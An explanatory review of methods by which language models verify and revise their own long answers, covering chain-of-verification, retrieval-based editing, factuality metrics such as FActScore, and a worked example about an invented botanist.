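# How language models check and revise their own long answers with verification questions and retrieved evidence

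## Drafting, questioning and revising a long answer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. When someone asks it for a biography or a summary of a law, it builds the answer one fragment at a time. The answer may contain false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, and these read just like the true ones.

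One group of methods corrects errors by having the model check and revise its own answer. The model writes a draft, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them from memory or with a search engine, and rewrites whatever fails. This is cheap because it needs no human checker, but the model has to find its own mistakes. How well it works depends on how often the model repeats the draft's errors when checking it.

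### Why long answers mix true and false claims

A long answer makes many claims, each of which can be true or false by itself. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators split machine-written biographies into claims and check each one against Wikipedia. A ChatGPT biography of about 155 words contained 35 claims on average, and Wikipedia supported 58.3% of them. Whole sentences often could not be labeled supported or unsupported, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both kinds of claim. Newer models make far fewer errors than the ChatGPT of 2023, but their long answers still mix supported and unsupported claims.

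Claims in the same answer rest on very different amounts of training text. Thousands of pages may give a famous person's nationality, but perhaps only one gives the year of her doctorate. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, the share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the best-documented people to 16% for the most obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also supported less often than claims near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that this is probably because writers put well-documented facts first and because an early mistake leads to later ones.

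The errors in one answer can also differ in kind. *DECK* (2026), a taxonomy of hallucinations, describes a biography that repeats a common misconception next to invented dates. If someone asks the model again, the invented dates will probably change and the misconception will not. A wrong answer that comes back each time is a self-consistent error. (*DECK*'s own experiments cover short answers only, so the biography is an illustration.)

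A single grade for the whole answer hides most of this. Suppose each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with seven claims then has a 19% chance of containing an error, and an answer with thirty claims has a 60% chance, though the individual claims are equally reliable. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) shows this effect among eight systems that search legal texts before answering. On questions about the EU's data protection regulation, three of the eight had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20.1% of their answers, but their error rates per claim were 1.5%, 3.0% and 3.4%. The system with the lowest rate wrote the longest answers, about 18 claims each, so it had more chances to make an error.

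Counting errors by claim and by response can also show different amounts of progress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's individual claims are 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, while its full responses are 18% less likely to contain any error. A lawyer who needs a document without errors may care more about the second number, but someone revising a draft needs to know which claims are wrong.

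### The four steps

The common procedure is to draft, write verification questions, answer them, and revise. Take an invented botanist, Ilona Varga, and suppose that a model drafts this biography of her:

> Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist, born in Szeged in 1902. She took her doctorate in Vienna in 1931 and then taught in Prague. Her 1948 book on alpine mosses won a state prize.

The draft makes ten claims: her nationality, profession, birthplace and birth year; where and when she earned her doctorate, and where she taught; that she wrote a book on mosses, when it was published, and that it won a prize. Suppose seven are true. The false ones are the birthplace (she was born in Pécs), the year of the doctorate (it was 1927) and the prize (the book won none). Each sentence contains one false claim, so a grader who accepts only sentences with no false claims gives the draft zero out of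 three.

In the second step, the model reads the draft and writes questions about it. In the third, it answers those questions and compares the answers with the draft to decide which claims to keep.

| Claim in the draft | Verification question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Szeged (false) | Where was Ilona Varga born? | Pécs | Fails, rightly |
| Doctorate in 1931 (false) | When did Ilona Varga take her doctorate? | 1931 | Passes, wrongly |
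| Taught in Prague (true) | Where did Ilona Varga teach after her doctorate? | Brno | Fails, wrongly |
| Book won a state prize (false) | What prizes did Ilona Varga's book win? | None | Fails, rightly |

In the fourth step the model rewrites the draft in the light of the answers:

> Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist, born in Pécs in 1902. She took her doctorate in Vienna in 1931 and then taught in Brno. She published a book on alpine mosses in 1948.

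The revision corrected the birthplace and removed the prize, but it kept the wrong year. The check also introduced a new error by replacing a correct detail with Brno. The model asked no verification questions about six of the ten claims.

### Where the answers come from

The answers in the third step can come from the model's memory or from retrieved text. In a closed-book check, the model answers using only what it learned in training. In a retrieval-based check, software sends the question to a search engine and gives the model the resulting passages to compare with the claim. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes chain-of-verification, in which the model checks its draft from memory alone. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method of the same name that searches the web and edits the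 draft to fit what it finds.

Relying on memory fails when the model never learned the fact or learned it wrongly. Relying on search can fail because there is no page on Ilona Varga, the top result is about a different woman with the same name, or the page is wrong. A citation doesn't guarantee that a sentence is supported, either. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, which searches before it writes, cited sources for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

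The parts of these procedures are older than 2022. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) tested machine-written summaries by generating questions from the summary, answering each one from both the summary and the source document, and scoring how well the two answers agreed. *LongSumEval* (2026) still checks summaries this way. In *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) had no source document to start from, so their system, known as EFEC, retrieved passages from Wikipedia. It then blanked out the words that seemed to determine whether a claim was true, and a trained model filled the blanks using the passages. They required a correction to address the error itself: "France is in South America" should become "France is in Europe", not "France is a republic", even though that is also true. Their best system of this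 type produced a proper correction for 24% of the claims. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google dialogue model that checked and revised its own replies. One stage drafted a reply, and another, trained on replies that crowdworkers had researched and rewritten, sent queries to a search tool and revised the draft. In one exchange, the draft said the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, although Miró's active years ended before her first solo exhibition. The searches found no support for the claim, and the final reply mentioned her Japanese flower arranging instead, a change of subject that the EFEC rule would not have allowed. Gao and colleagues then replaced the specially trained editor with a general-purpose model given a handful of worked examples.

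### What the checker can see

A prompt is the text a model receives, such as instructions, the user's question and any retrieved passages. The model's context is the prompt plus the words it has written so far. The model can draw only on this context and its weights. If a new prompt leaves out the draft, the model has no access to it, even though it wrote the draft a moment ago.

The designer can choose whether the model sees its draft while answering the verification questions. If the draft is in the context, it already contains the figure 1931 when the model reaches the question about the doctorate, and the model can easily repeat it. Dhuliawala and colleagues report that models tend to repeat their own false statements when these are in the context. Factored answering instead puts each verification question in a separate prompt without the draft. This takes more calls to the model, but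 they can run in parallel. The final prompt must include the draft again so that the model can revise it.

Hiding the draft prevents the model from copying an error from it when answering a verification question. The model can still make the same error again, because the same weights produce both answers. If it learned 1931 in training, it may well answer 1931 again when given a fresh prompt. The wording of a question can also repeat an assumption from the draft. For example, "Which state prize did Ilona Varga's book win?" assumes that the book won one. A carried-over error is any mistake in the draft that the model repeats or accepts when checking its own answer, whatever the cause.

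### Measuring the check and the result

A checker can pass a false claim (false acceptance) or fail a true one (false rejection). The check on Ilona Varga passed one of three false claims, a false acceptance rate of 33%, and failed one of seven true ones, a false rejection rate of 14%. Judging a checker requires both rates, because one that passes every claim, including false ones, has a false rejection rate of 0%.

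When Min and colleagues tried to replace their human annotators with a model, it erred mostly by accepting false claims. They gave ChatGPT individual claims from biographies it had written and asked whether each was true or false, without providing any documents. Its answers implied that the biographies were 90.1% correct, compared with 58.3% according to the annotators. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages lowered the model's estimate to 65.1%. Some of the gap between the human estimate and the model's estimate without documents may come from true claims that Wikipedia omits, but these are unlikely to account for thirty points.

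For the answer itself, the basic measure is precision, the share of its claims that are correct. In practice researchers count the claims that a chosen source supports. FActScore is precision in this sense. For an answer *y* with the set of claims *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, it is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals drop out of the sum. The definition assumes that support is beyond dispute, that every claim weighs the same, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

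"Unsupported" also covers claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For one of the legal systems that Das and colleagues tested, the error rate per claim was 5.6% with unsupported claims included and 1.5% with contradicted claims alone. The choice of evidence can change scores much more, so FActScore-like scores from different papers are not directly comparable. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) prompted six models for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore set and found precision between 6% and 14%. Those models are newer than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the low scores are more likely due to thinner retrieved evidence than to weaker models.

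Recall is the share of required facts that an answer contains. It is harder to measure than precision because someone has to decide which facts are required. Jafari and colleagues extract these facts from retrieved documents and can weight each one by its importance. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method, dividing the number of supported claims by an expected number and capping the result at 1. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high.

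Suppose a good short biography of Ilona Varga should contain fourteen facts, including the seven true claims in the draft, her real birthplace and the real year of her doctorate.

| Version | Claims | True | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 10 | 7 | 70% | 50% | 0.58 |
| Revision shown above | 9 | 7 | 78% | 50% | 0.61 |
| Draft with the three false claims deleted | 7 | 7 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
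| Draft with place and year corrected, prize deleted | 9 | 9 | 100% | 64% | 0.78 |
| "Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist." | 2 | 2 | 100% | 14% | 0.25 |

The last three versions all have perfect precision, but one of them contains almost no information. Judging a reviser on precision alone encourages that kind of version, because deleting a doubtful claim is safer than correcting it. The same thing happens with real models. When Luo and colleagues applied a method that makes a model decline questions it is likely to get wrong, the combined score of Qwen3-8B, an open model, fell from 65.6 to 30.2 on average over five benchmarks. OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT traffic with browsing switched on show a milder effect. A smaller share of gpt-5-main's claims were incorrect than of GPT-4o's (9.6% against 12.9%), but gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9 against 6.8).

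Edits based on retrieved text need two more measures. One is attribution, which means support by an identified source. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement as attributable if an ordinary listener would agree with it once "According to this source" is added in front. Gao and colleagues adapted this framework, scoring each sentence 1 or 0 and averaging the scores. An attributed statement can still be false if the source is wrong.

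An editor could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the draft with the retrieved page, since the page supports its own claims. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure preservation, which is how much of the draft's intent and wording survives. A human judge gives 1 if the revision fully keeps the draft's intent and 0 otherwise. The preservation score is this number multiplied by a wording score, which is one minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the draft, with a minimum of zero. Changing 1931 to 1927 in a 179-character biography takes two edits, so the wording score is 0.99. Cutting that biography to "Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist." gives a wording score of 0.21, and the preservation score is zero if the judge finds the intent lost.

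## Why a second question could catch an error in the first answer

A model can catch errors in its own draft even though it uses the same weights for writing and checking. Answering a question about one fact is easier than writing a long answer, a fresh prompt removes the influence of the draft, and recognising a wrong answer may draw on different information from producing one. The main reason for doubt is that anything false the model learned in training can affect both the draft and the check.

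### Narrow questions and fresh prompts

A model writing a long answer has to choose which facts to include as well as recall them, but to answer a verification question it needs to supply only one fact. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, for lists such as politicians born in a given city. Only about 17% of the names it gave were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of the verification questions about individual names. The verification questions were probably easier, though, because "Where was this politician born?" goes from a person to a city, while listing politicians born in Boston goes from a city to people.

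In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small open models 3,000 questions, both alone and combined into 600 long queries, each with five questions about one Wikipedia topic. Almost all of the models were more accurate when a question stood alone. Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact requested to 30% on the fifth.

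A narrow question recovers some facts that the model knows but got wrong in the long answer, though not facts it never learned. For most models, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong in 73–78% of cases, and more often both wrong. But two wrong answers can differ, which is enough to cast doubt on the draft, so a check can catch an error even when the model doesn't know the correct answer.

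Hiding the draft prevents copying, and it might also help if one error in the draft makes others more likely. The evidence that errors have this effect is mixed. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. But half their topics came from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, and a model that knows little about a topic will make several errors in a row even if none causes the next.

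Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether an early error causes later ones. They made the first sentence of biographies written by GPT-4o false, then had the model continue from there. The share of supported claims in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the text after the first sentence was no worse overall. They conclude that long answers become less accurate mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows well. If so, a fresh prompt helps mainly by preventing the model from copying its earlier answer.

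### Recognising an answer and producing one

People often recognise a name they couldn't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as which made-up drug cures a made-up disease. During training, they asked each model both to produce the answers and to judge whether candidate answers were correct. The models learned to judge candidates before they could produce the answers, and they kept this ability longer when training moved on to unrelated facts. One likely reason is that judging is a choice between two words, while producing an answer means picking the right sequence from the whole vocabulary.

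Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score to check, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. But the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model would probably reject fewer of its own errors, since it has already chosen them over the alternatives.

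Models can also accept outdated claims when asked to recognize a correct answer. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models began to produce the new answer but accepted both as correct. If a draft names a former minister as the current one, a model may therefore answer yes to "Is she the minister?" even though it would give the new name if asked "Who is the minister?" Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims in yes/no questions whether they were right or wrong. Open questions avoid this problem, but they require the model to produce an answer again, which is harder than recognizing one.

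### First-order and second-order confidence

A theory from psychology explains when people can notice their own mistakes. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) consider someone who must say whether an object is moving left or right. The true direction, *d*, is −1 for left and 1 for right. The person has a noisy internal signal, $X_{act}$, centred on *d*, and says "right" if the signal is above zero.

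In a first-order account, the person's confidence comes from the same signal as their answer. If the signal favors "right", the person says "right", so the chosen answer always seems at least 50% likely to be correct. The person can feel unsure but can't conclude the other answer was better.

In a second-order account, confidence comes from another signal, $X_{conf}$, which is related to the first but not identical. The person combines it with the choice already made to estimate the chance *z* that the choice was right:

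$$z = P(\text{choice} = d \mid X_{conf},\ \text{choice},\ \Sigma)$$

Here Σ describes how noisy the two signals are and how strongly they correlate. If someone says "left" and $X_{conf}$ then points firmly to the right, *z* falls below one half and the person detects the error. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, error detection worked best when the second signal was precise, and it disappeared as the correlation approached 1 because the two signals had the same errors.

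In a postdecisional account, new evidence arrives after the choice. For a language model, the closest equivalent is a web search.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models. The first-order signal is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. If the model always picks the most probable next word, this signal favors the answer it chose, so it can't show that a different answer would have been better. A low probability can still indicate doubt, because when there are many possible answers, even the most probable one may have only a 30% chance of being right.

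Kumaran and colleagues propose that the model forms a second signal once the answer is complete, when it can process the question and answer together. To test this, they showed Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Among the wrong answers, the confidence the model had stated earlier predicted which ones it would reject, while word probabilities did no better than chance. The model's judgments therefore use some information beyond the probabilities that produced the answer, although the model still accepted most of its wrong answers.

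This second signal depends on the model seeing its answer. Fleming and Daw likewise predict that people judge a choice better after making it, because the choice carries information. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two human experiments that support this prediction. Factored answering hides the draft, so the model answers without this information. It has to recall the fact again and can use recognition only when it later compares the new answer with the old one.

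### One memory for both passes

Checking a completed sudoku takes much less work than solving one. Checking a date isn't easier in the same way, because a model without documents can't work out whether the date is right. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that checking should therefore add little on trivia questions, since a model needs to have learned the same fact to answer the question or to judge the answer.

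*Mind the Gap* tested Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 3,610 trivia questions, and the models answered between 14% and 41% correctly. The researchers then had each model score its own answers and favored the ones with high scores, which raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Davidson and colleagues, who gave models candidate answers to judge, whereas the Qwen-2 models had to judge their own. The advantage of recognition also depends on how much training text covers a fact. Davidson and colleagues found that recognition helped most for facts with intermediate coverage. Models could neither produce nor recognise facts with very little coverage, and could do both for facts with a lot.

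In the same study, more reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how accurately the models produced answers or judged candidate answers overall. Using a different model as the checker may help, but different models share some errors. On questions about stock-market prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate, yet they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

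Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argues that the value of a second pass depends on what information it uses that the first did not. A fresh prompt can bring out knowledge that the model failed to use in the draft. But agreement between the model's answers is weak evidence that they are true, because the model can also repeat the same error.

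### What deletion does to precision

A simple model shows how a checker's errors affect the finished answer. It is an illustration, not a published result. Let *p* be the share of true claims in the draft, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. Suppose the system deletes every claim that fails. The true claims that remain make up *p*(1 − *r*) of the original draft, and the false ones make up (1 − *p*)*a*. The new precision is

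$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)a}$$

Dividing the true share by the false share makes the effect easier to see:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-r}{a}$$

When a draft contains both true and false claims, checking improves precision only if the checker passes false claims less often than true ones (*a* < 1 − *r*). A checker that passes 70% of claims at random shortens the answer but doesn't make it more precise on average.

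If a draft has 20 claims, 14 of them true, and the checker has *a* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.1, an average of 12.6 true claims and 2.4 false ones remain after checking. Precision rises from 0.70 to 0.84, but the checker also removes an average of 1.4 true claims. The table compares this case with three others.

| True claims in draft | *a* | *r* | True claims kept | False claims kept | Precision before | Precision after |
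|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 12.6 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 17.1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The last row applies the first row's checker to a better draft, where it deletes 1.9 true claims and only 0.6 false ones. With these error rates, the checker deletes more true claims than false ones whenever the draft's precision is above about 86%. Whether checking is still worthwhile then depends on how much more harm a false claim does than a missing true one.

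A system that rewrites claims that fail verification, instead of deleting them, adds a true claim when the new answer is right but replaces one error with another when the new answer is wrong.

### Repeated errors and missed disagreements

With factored answering, a false claim can pass in two ways. The model may repeat the error when it answers the verification question, as when it gave 1931 again for Ilona Varga's doctorate. Or it may give a different answer, such as 1927, but miss the disagreement when it compares this with the draft. Let *s* be the chance of a repeated error and *m* the chance of missing a real disagreement. If a repeated error always passes, then

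$$a = s + (1-s)m$$

Since *m* can't be less than zero, *a* can't be less than *s*. Comparing the two answers more carefully can catch more disagreements, but not an error that both answers share. The formula also assumes that the model asks about every claim. A false claim with no verification question passes, which raises *a* further.

Suppose that two of the six false claims in the example are misconceptions that the model always repeats, and the other four are guesses that change each time. Then *s* is one third. If the model misses a tenth of real disagreements, *a* is 0.4, as before. Perfect comparison would lower *a* only to one third, because the two misconceptions would remain. Precision would rise from 0.84 to 0.86.

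Running the same check again would help little. The first round leaves the two misconceptions and an average of 0.4 guesses. A second round would reduce the average number of guesses to 0.04 but leave both misconceptions. If it also wrongly rejected a tenth of the remaining true claims, it would delete about 1.3 of them and raise precision by less than 0.01. If the two rounds made independent errors, fewer than one false claim would remain on average.

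The correlation in Fleming and Daw's theory plays a similar role to *s*. In both cases, the second judgment is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. Finding out how often real models repeat their errors requires experiments.

Retrieval replaces *s* with *e*, the probability that the evidence is missing, wrong or misread in a way that leaves a false claim unchallenged. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is then *e* + (1 − *e*)*m*. If *e* is 0.2 and *m* is still 0.1, *a* falls from 0.4 to 0.28. If the false rejection rate stays the same, precision in the example rises to 0.88.

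The gain depends on *e* being lower than *s*, which is most likely when the model holds a misconception that reliable pages correct. Obscure facts may have no useful page. A system that keeps claims when it finds no evidence will then accept more false ones, while a system that deletes them will reject more true ones. Huang also warns that several retrieved pages may derive from a single article, so their agreement may provide no more independent evidence than one page.

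## Closed-book experiments: chain-of-verification

Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta introduced chain-of-verification in 2023 (final version published in 2024). The method made Llama 65B's answers much more precise, mostly because the model removed false claims and less often because it corrected them. Other researchers have since tested the method on newer models, but only on short answers and reasoning problems, with results ranging from large gains to none.

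### What each prompt contains

The paper's main example is the request "Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York", which ChatGPT had answered with several wrong names. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. Given the request and the draft, the model then writes a question about each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" It answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. Finally, given the draft and these answers, it writes a new list that leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg, keeps Trump and includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

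Llama 65B was trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so each prompt had to include worked examples for it to imitate. Dhuliawala and colleagues printed the biography prompts in their 2023 preprint. The planning prompt gives the request and one sentence of the draft at a time, because longer prompts would have exceeded the model's context limit. The model writes out each fact it finds in the sentence, followed by a question about it. The answering prompt contains three example questions with answers, then the new question. The revision prompt gives the original sentence, the words "From another source", and the verification questions with their answers. The model then writes a sentence consistent with both.

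The answers come from the same model, although the wording presents them as independent evidence from another source. This may make the model more willing to give up a claim, but the experiments did not test the wording separately.

The paper compares four variants, which differ in what the model sees when it answers the questions and when it compares the answers with the draft:

- In the joint variant, one prompt contains the request and the draft, and the model writes each question with its answer straight after it. The draft and all earlier answers are therefore in the context.
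- In the two-step variant, the model writes the questions in a prompt that contains the draft and answers them in another prompt that does not. All the questions share that second prompt, so one answer can still influence the next.
- In the factored variant, software splits up the list of questions and gives each one its own prompt.
- Factor+revise adds a further prompt for each question, containing the fact from the draft, the question and the new answer. The model labels the fact consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent, and copies out whatever part agrees. The other three variants leave this comparison to the final rewrite.

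| Variant | Draft in view when answering | Other questions in view | Separate comparison | Calls for *n* questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Two-step | No | Yes | No | 4 |
| Factored | No | No | No | *n* + 3 |
| Factor+revise | No | No | Yes | 2*n* + 3 |

These counts assume that the model plans all its questions in one call. For biographies it planned them sentence by sentence, and Dhuliawala and colleagues put the worst case for factor+revise at 1 + *s* + 2*f* calls: one for the draft, one for planning per sentence (*s*), and two for answering and comparing per fact (*f*). They leave out a final rewrite, presumably because software can join the consistent facts. The biography of Ilona Varga, with three sentences and ten claims, would take 24 calls by this formula and 23 by the simpler one.

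Other methods of the time needed a similar number of model calls. SelfCheckGPT has the model write several more answers and tests each sentence of the draft against them, which would take 17 calls for the same biography with the paper's settings. ChatProtect, which searches for sentences that the model contradicts when asked again, would take 28. If chain-of-verification runs its answering calls in parallel, the user waits for about five rounds of calls, regardless of the number of questions.

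In the paper's second example, which also uses the explicit comparison, a user asks for the main cause of the Mexican–American War. The model drafts an answer saying that the war lasted from 1846 to 1848 and followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and that Mexico still considered Texas part of its territory although Texas had broken away in the revolution of 1835. When the model answers a separate question about when Texas seceded, it gives 1836. The comparison step marks the fact as inconsistent, and the revision drops everything after the annexation. The remaining text is true but omits Mexico's claim to Texas, which explains why the annexation led to war. Changing 1835 to 1836 would have corrected the draft without losing that explanation.

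### Results with Llama 65B

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, comparing it each time with the same model's unchecked draft:

- For 56 list questions they used Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked for people of a given profession born in a given city. Each question had about 600 correct answers in the database. Since the model names only a few people, they measured precision and not recall.
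- Another 55 list questions came from Wikipedia categories, such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films". These had about eight correct answers each.
- MultiSpanQA supplied 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. The test normally comes with a passage to read, but here the model had to answer from memory.
- For biographies they took their prompts from Min and colleagues and computed FActScore automatically, using a Llama-based model that checked each claim against retrieved text.

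| Task and measure | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Wikipedia categories, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | not tested |
| MultiSpanQA, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 | not tested |
| Biographies, FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | not tested | 63.7 | 71.4 |

Every variant improved on the draft, but factored answering was not always the best. Two-step answering did better on the Wikidata lists, and the two methods were almost level on the categories. These gaps are too small to rank the variants. Multiplying the Wikidata averages by the 56 questions gives about 38 wrong names for two-step and 44 for factored, with about 21 correct names for each. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

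The category questions were also hard for other systems of that period. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025), which reviews results on questions from the same source, cites a ChatGPT-based method with a precision of 0.123 and a recall of 0.104.

On biographies, chain-of-verification raised Llama 65B's FActScore above those of ChatGPT (58.7) and PerplexityAI (61.6), which uses a search engine. PerplexityAI stayed ahead on the rarest facts, about which models remember little. The comparison with ChatGPT also doesn't account for length. ChatGPT's biographies contained 34.7 facts on average and the revised Llama biographies 12.3, so ChatGPT's would have had about 20 supported facts to Llama's 9. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether length alone explained the low scores of wordier models by cutting Llama 2 70B Chat's biographies to ten sentences, which raised its FActScore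 only from 41.3 to 42.7.

All these figures describe models from 2023 or earlier and may not hold for newer models. Five out of six names in Llama 65B's Wikidata drafts were wrong, so the check had many errors to remove. A model that makes fewer errors has less to gain, and its remaining errors may be harder to catch.

### How much of the gain came from deletion

On the Wikidata lists, the two-step variant reduced wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but it also reduced correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. The revised answers lost about a third of the correct names, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call a relatively small reduction, and it is small compared with the fall in wrong names. Over the 56 questions, the averages imply that the revision removed about 127 wrong names and 12 correct ones. They also imply that at least 62% of the revised answers contained no correct names, compared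 with at least 41% of the drafts.

The category results are harder to interpret because some of the published figures conflict. For the two-step variant, the paper reports 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong names per answer, which would give a precision of 0.49, but it lists the precision as 0.21. The factored variant's 0.52 correct and 1.52 wrong names would give 0.25, slightly above the reported 0.22. The preprint and the published version contain the same numbers. If the counts are right, two-step was far better than factored. But if the precision is right, two-step left nearly four times as many wrong names as the paper reports. In either case, the revised lists kept about nine tenths of the correct names, a much smaller loss than on Wikidata.

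The MultiSpanQA results are the clearest sign that the method can do more than delete answers. With factored answering, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting answers can't raise recall, so the model must have added correct answers missing from its drafts.

Multiplying the average FActScore by the average number of facts per biography gives only a rough count of supported and unsupported facts, because long and short biographies may differ in accuracy.

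| Biographies | FActScore | Facts | Supported (estimate) | Unsupported (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B, draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3, draft | 45.3 | 15.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-3, factor+revise | 68.6 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

Factor+revise removed about half of the unsupported facts from Llama 65B's biographies, but also about half a supported fact per biography, which is a good trade for most purposes. The last two rows come from a run on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did the checking. The pattern is the same, but the biographies lost somewhat more supported facts.

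The GPT-3 runs also show that a method can easily raise its FActScore by removing facts. SelfCheckGPT reached 76.5 at its strictest setting, well above chain-of-verification, but it left only 3.0 facts per biography. Dhuliawala and colleagues chose milder settings for their main comparison. At those settings, SelfCheckGPT scored about 61 and kept six facts, while chain-of-verification scored higher and kept more facts.

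If the revisions only deleted material, these figures would also give the checker's error rates. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step variant would have had a false acceptance rate of 23% and a false rejection rate of 36%. For biographies, factor+revise would have had rates of 48% and 5%, making it far more lenient. One reason may be that a list entry depends on a single answer. If the model gave the wrong birthplace for a politician born in Boston, it would remove the name from the list, whereas in a biography it would remove only one detail from a sentence.

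The biography results do not show why about half of the unsupported facts remained after revision. The model may never have asked about the claim, repeated the error when it answered without seeing the draft, or failed to notice that its answer disagreed with the draft. Some of these facts may also be true but absent from the text that the scorer retrieved.

### Which parts of the method matter

Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks. Compared with the joint variant, factored answering raised precision by 0.03 on the Wikidata lists and 0.07 on the categories, F1 by 0.02 on MultiSpanQA, and FActScore on biographies by 2.9 points. This supports the idea that a model copies from a visible draft, but copying can't have been very common on most of the tasks, because the joint variant, which leaves the draft visible, achieved 4.9 of the 7.8 points gained by factored answering on biographies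 and 0.12 of the 0.15 on the Wikidata lists. The categories were the only task where most of the gain depended on hiding the draft.

The variants differ in more than whether the model can see the draft. Factored answering gives each question a fresh prompt, while the joint variant has the model plan and answer the questions in a single prompt, where it can see its earlier answers. Comparing the two-step and joint variants comes closer to isolating the draft's effect, because the two-step variant hides the draft but keeps the questions together. It scored 0.07 higher than the joint variant on the Wikidata lists and 0.06 higher on the categories.

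The paper tests the wording of the verification questions only on the category task. In one condition, software filled in a template that asked whether each item answered the original question. In the others, the model wrote its own questions, either yes/no or open-ended.

| Type of question | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| Template, yes/no | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Model-written, yes/no | 0.15 | 0.19 |
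| Model-written, open | 0.15 | 0.22 |

In the factored column, the model's open questions score 0.06 higher than the template's yes/no questions, but this gap combines two changes. Having the model write the yes/no questions adds 0.03, and making them open adds another 0.03. On lists of this length, each step amounts to three or four names in the whole test. The direction of both effects is plausible, but the results are weak evidence for their size.

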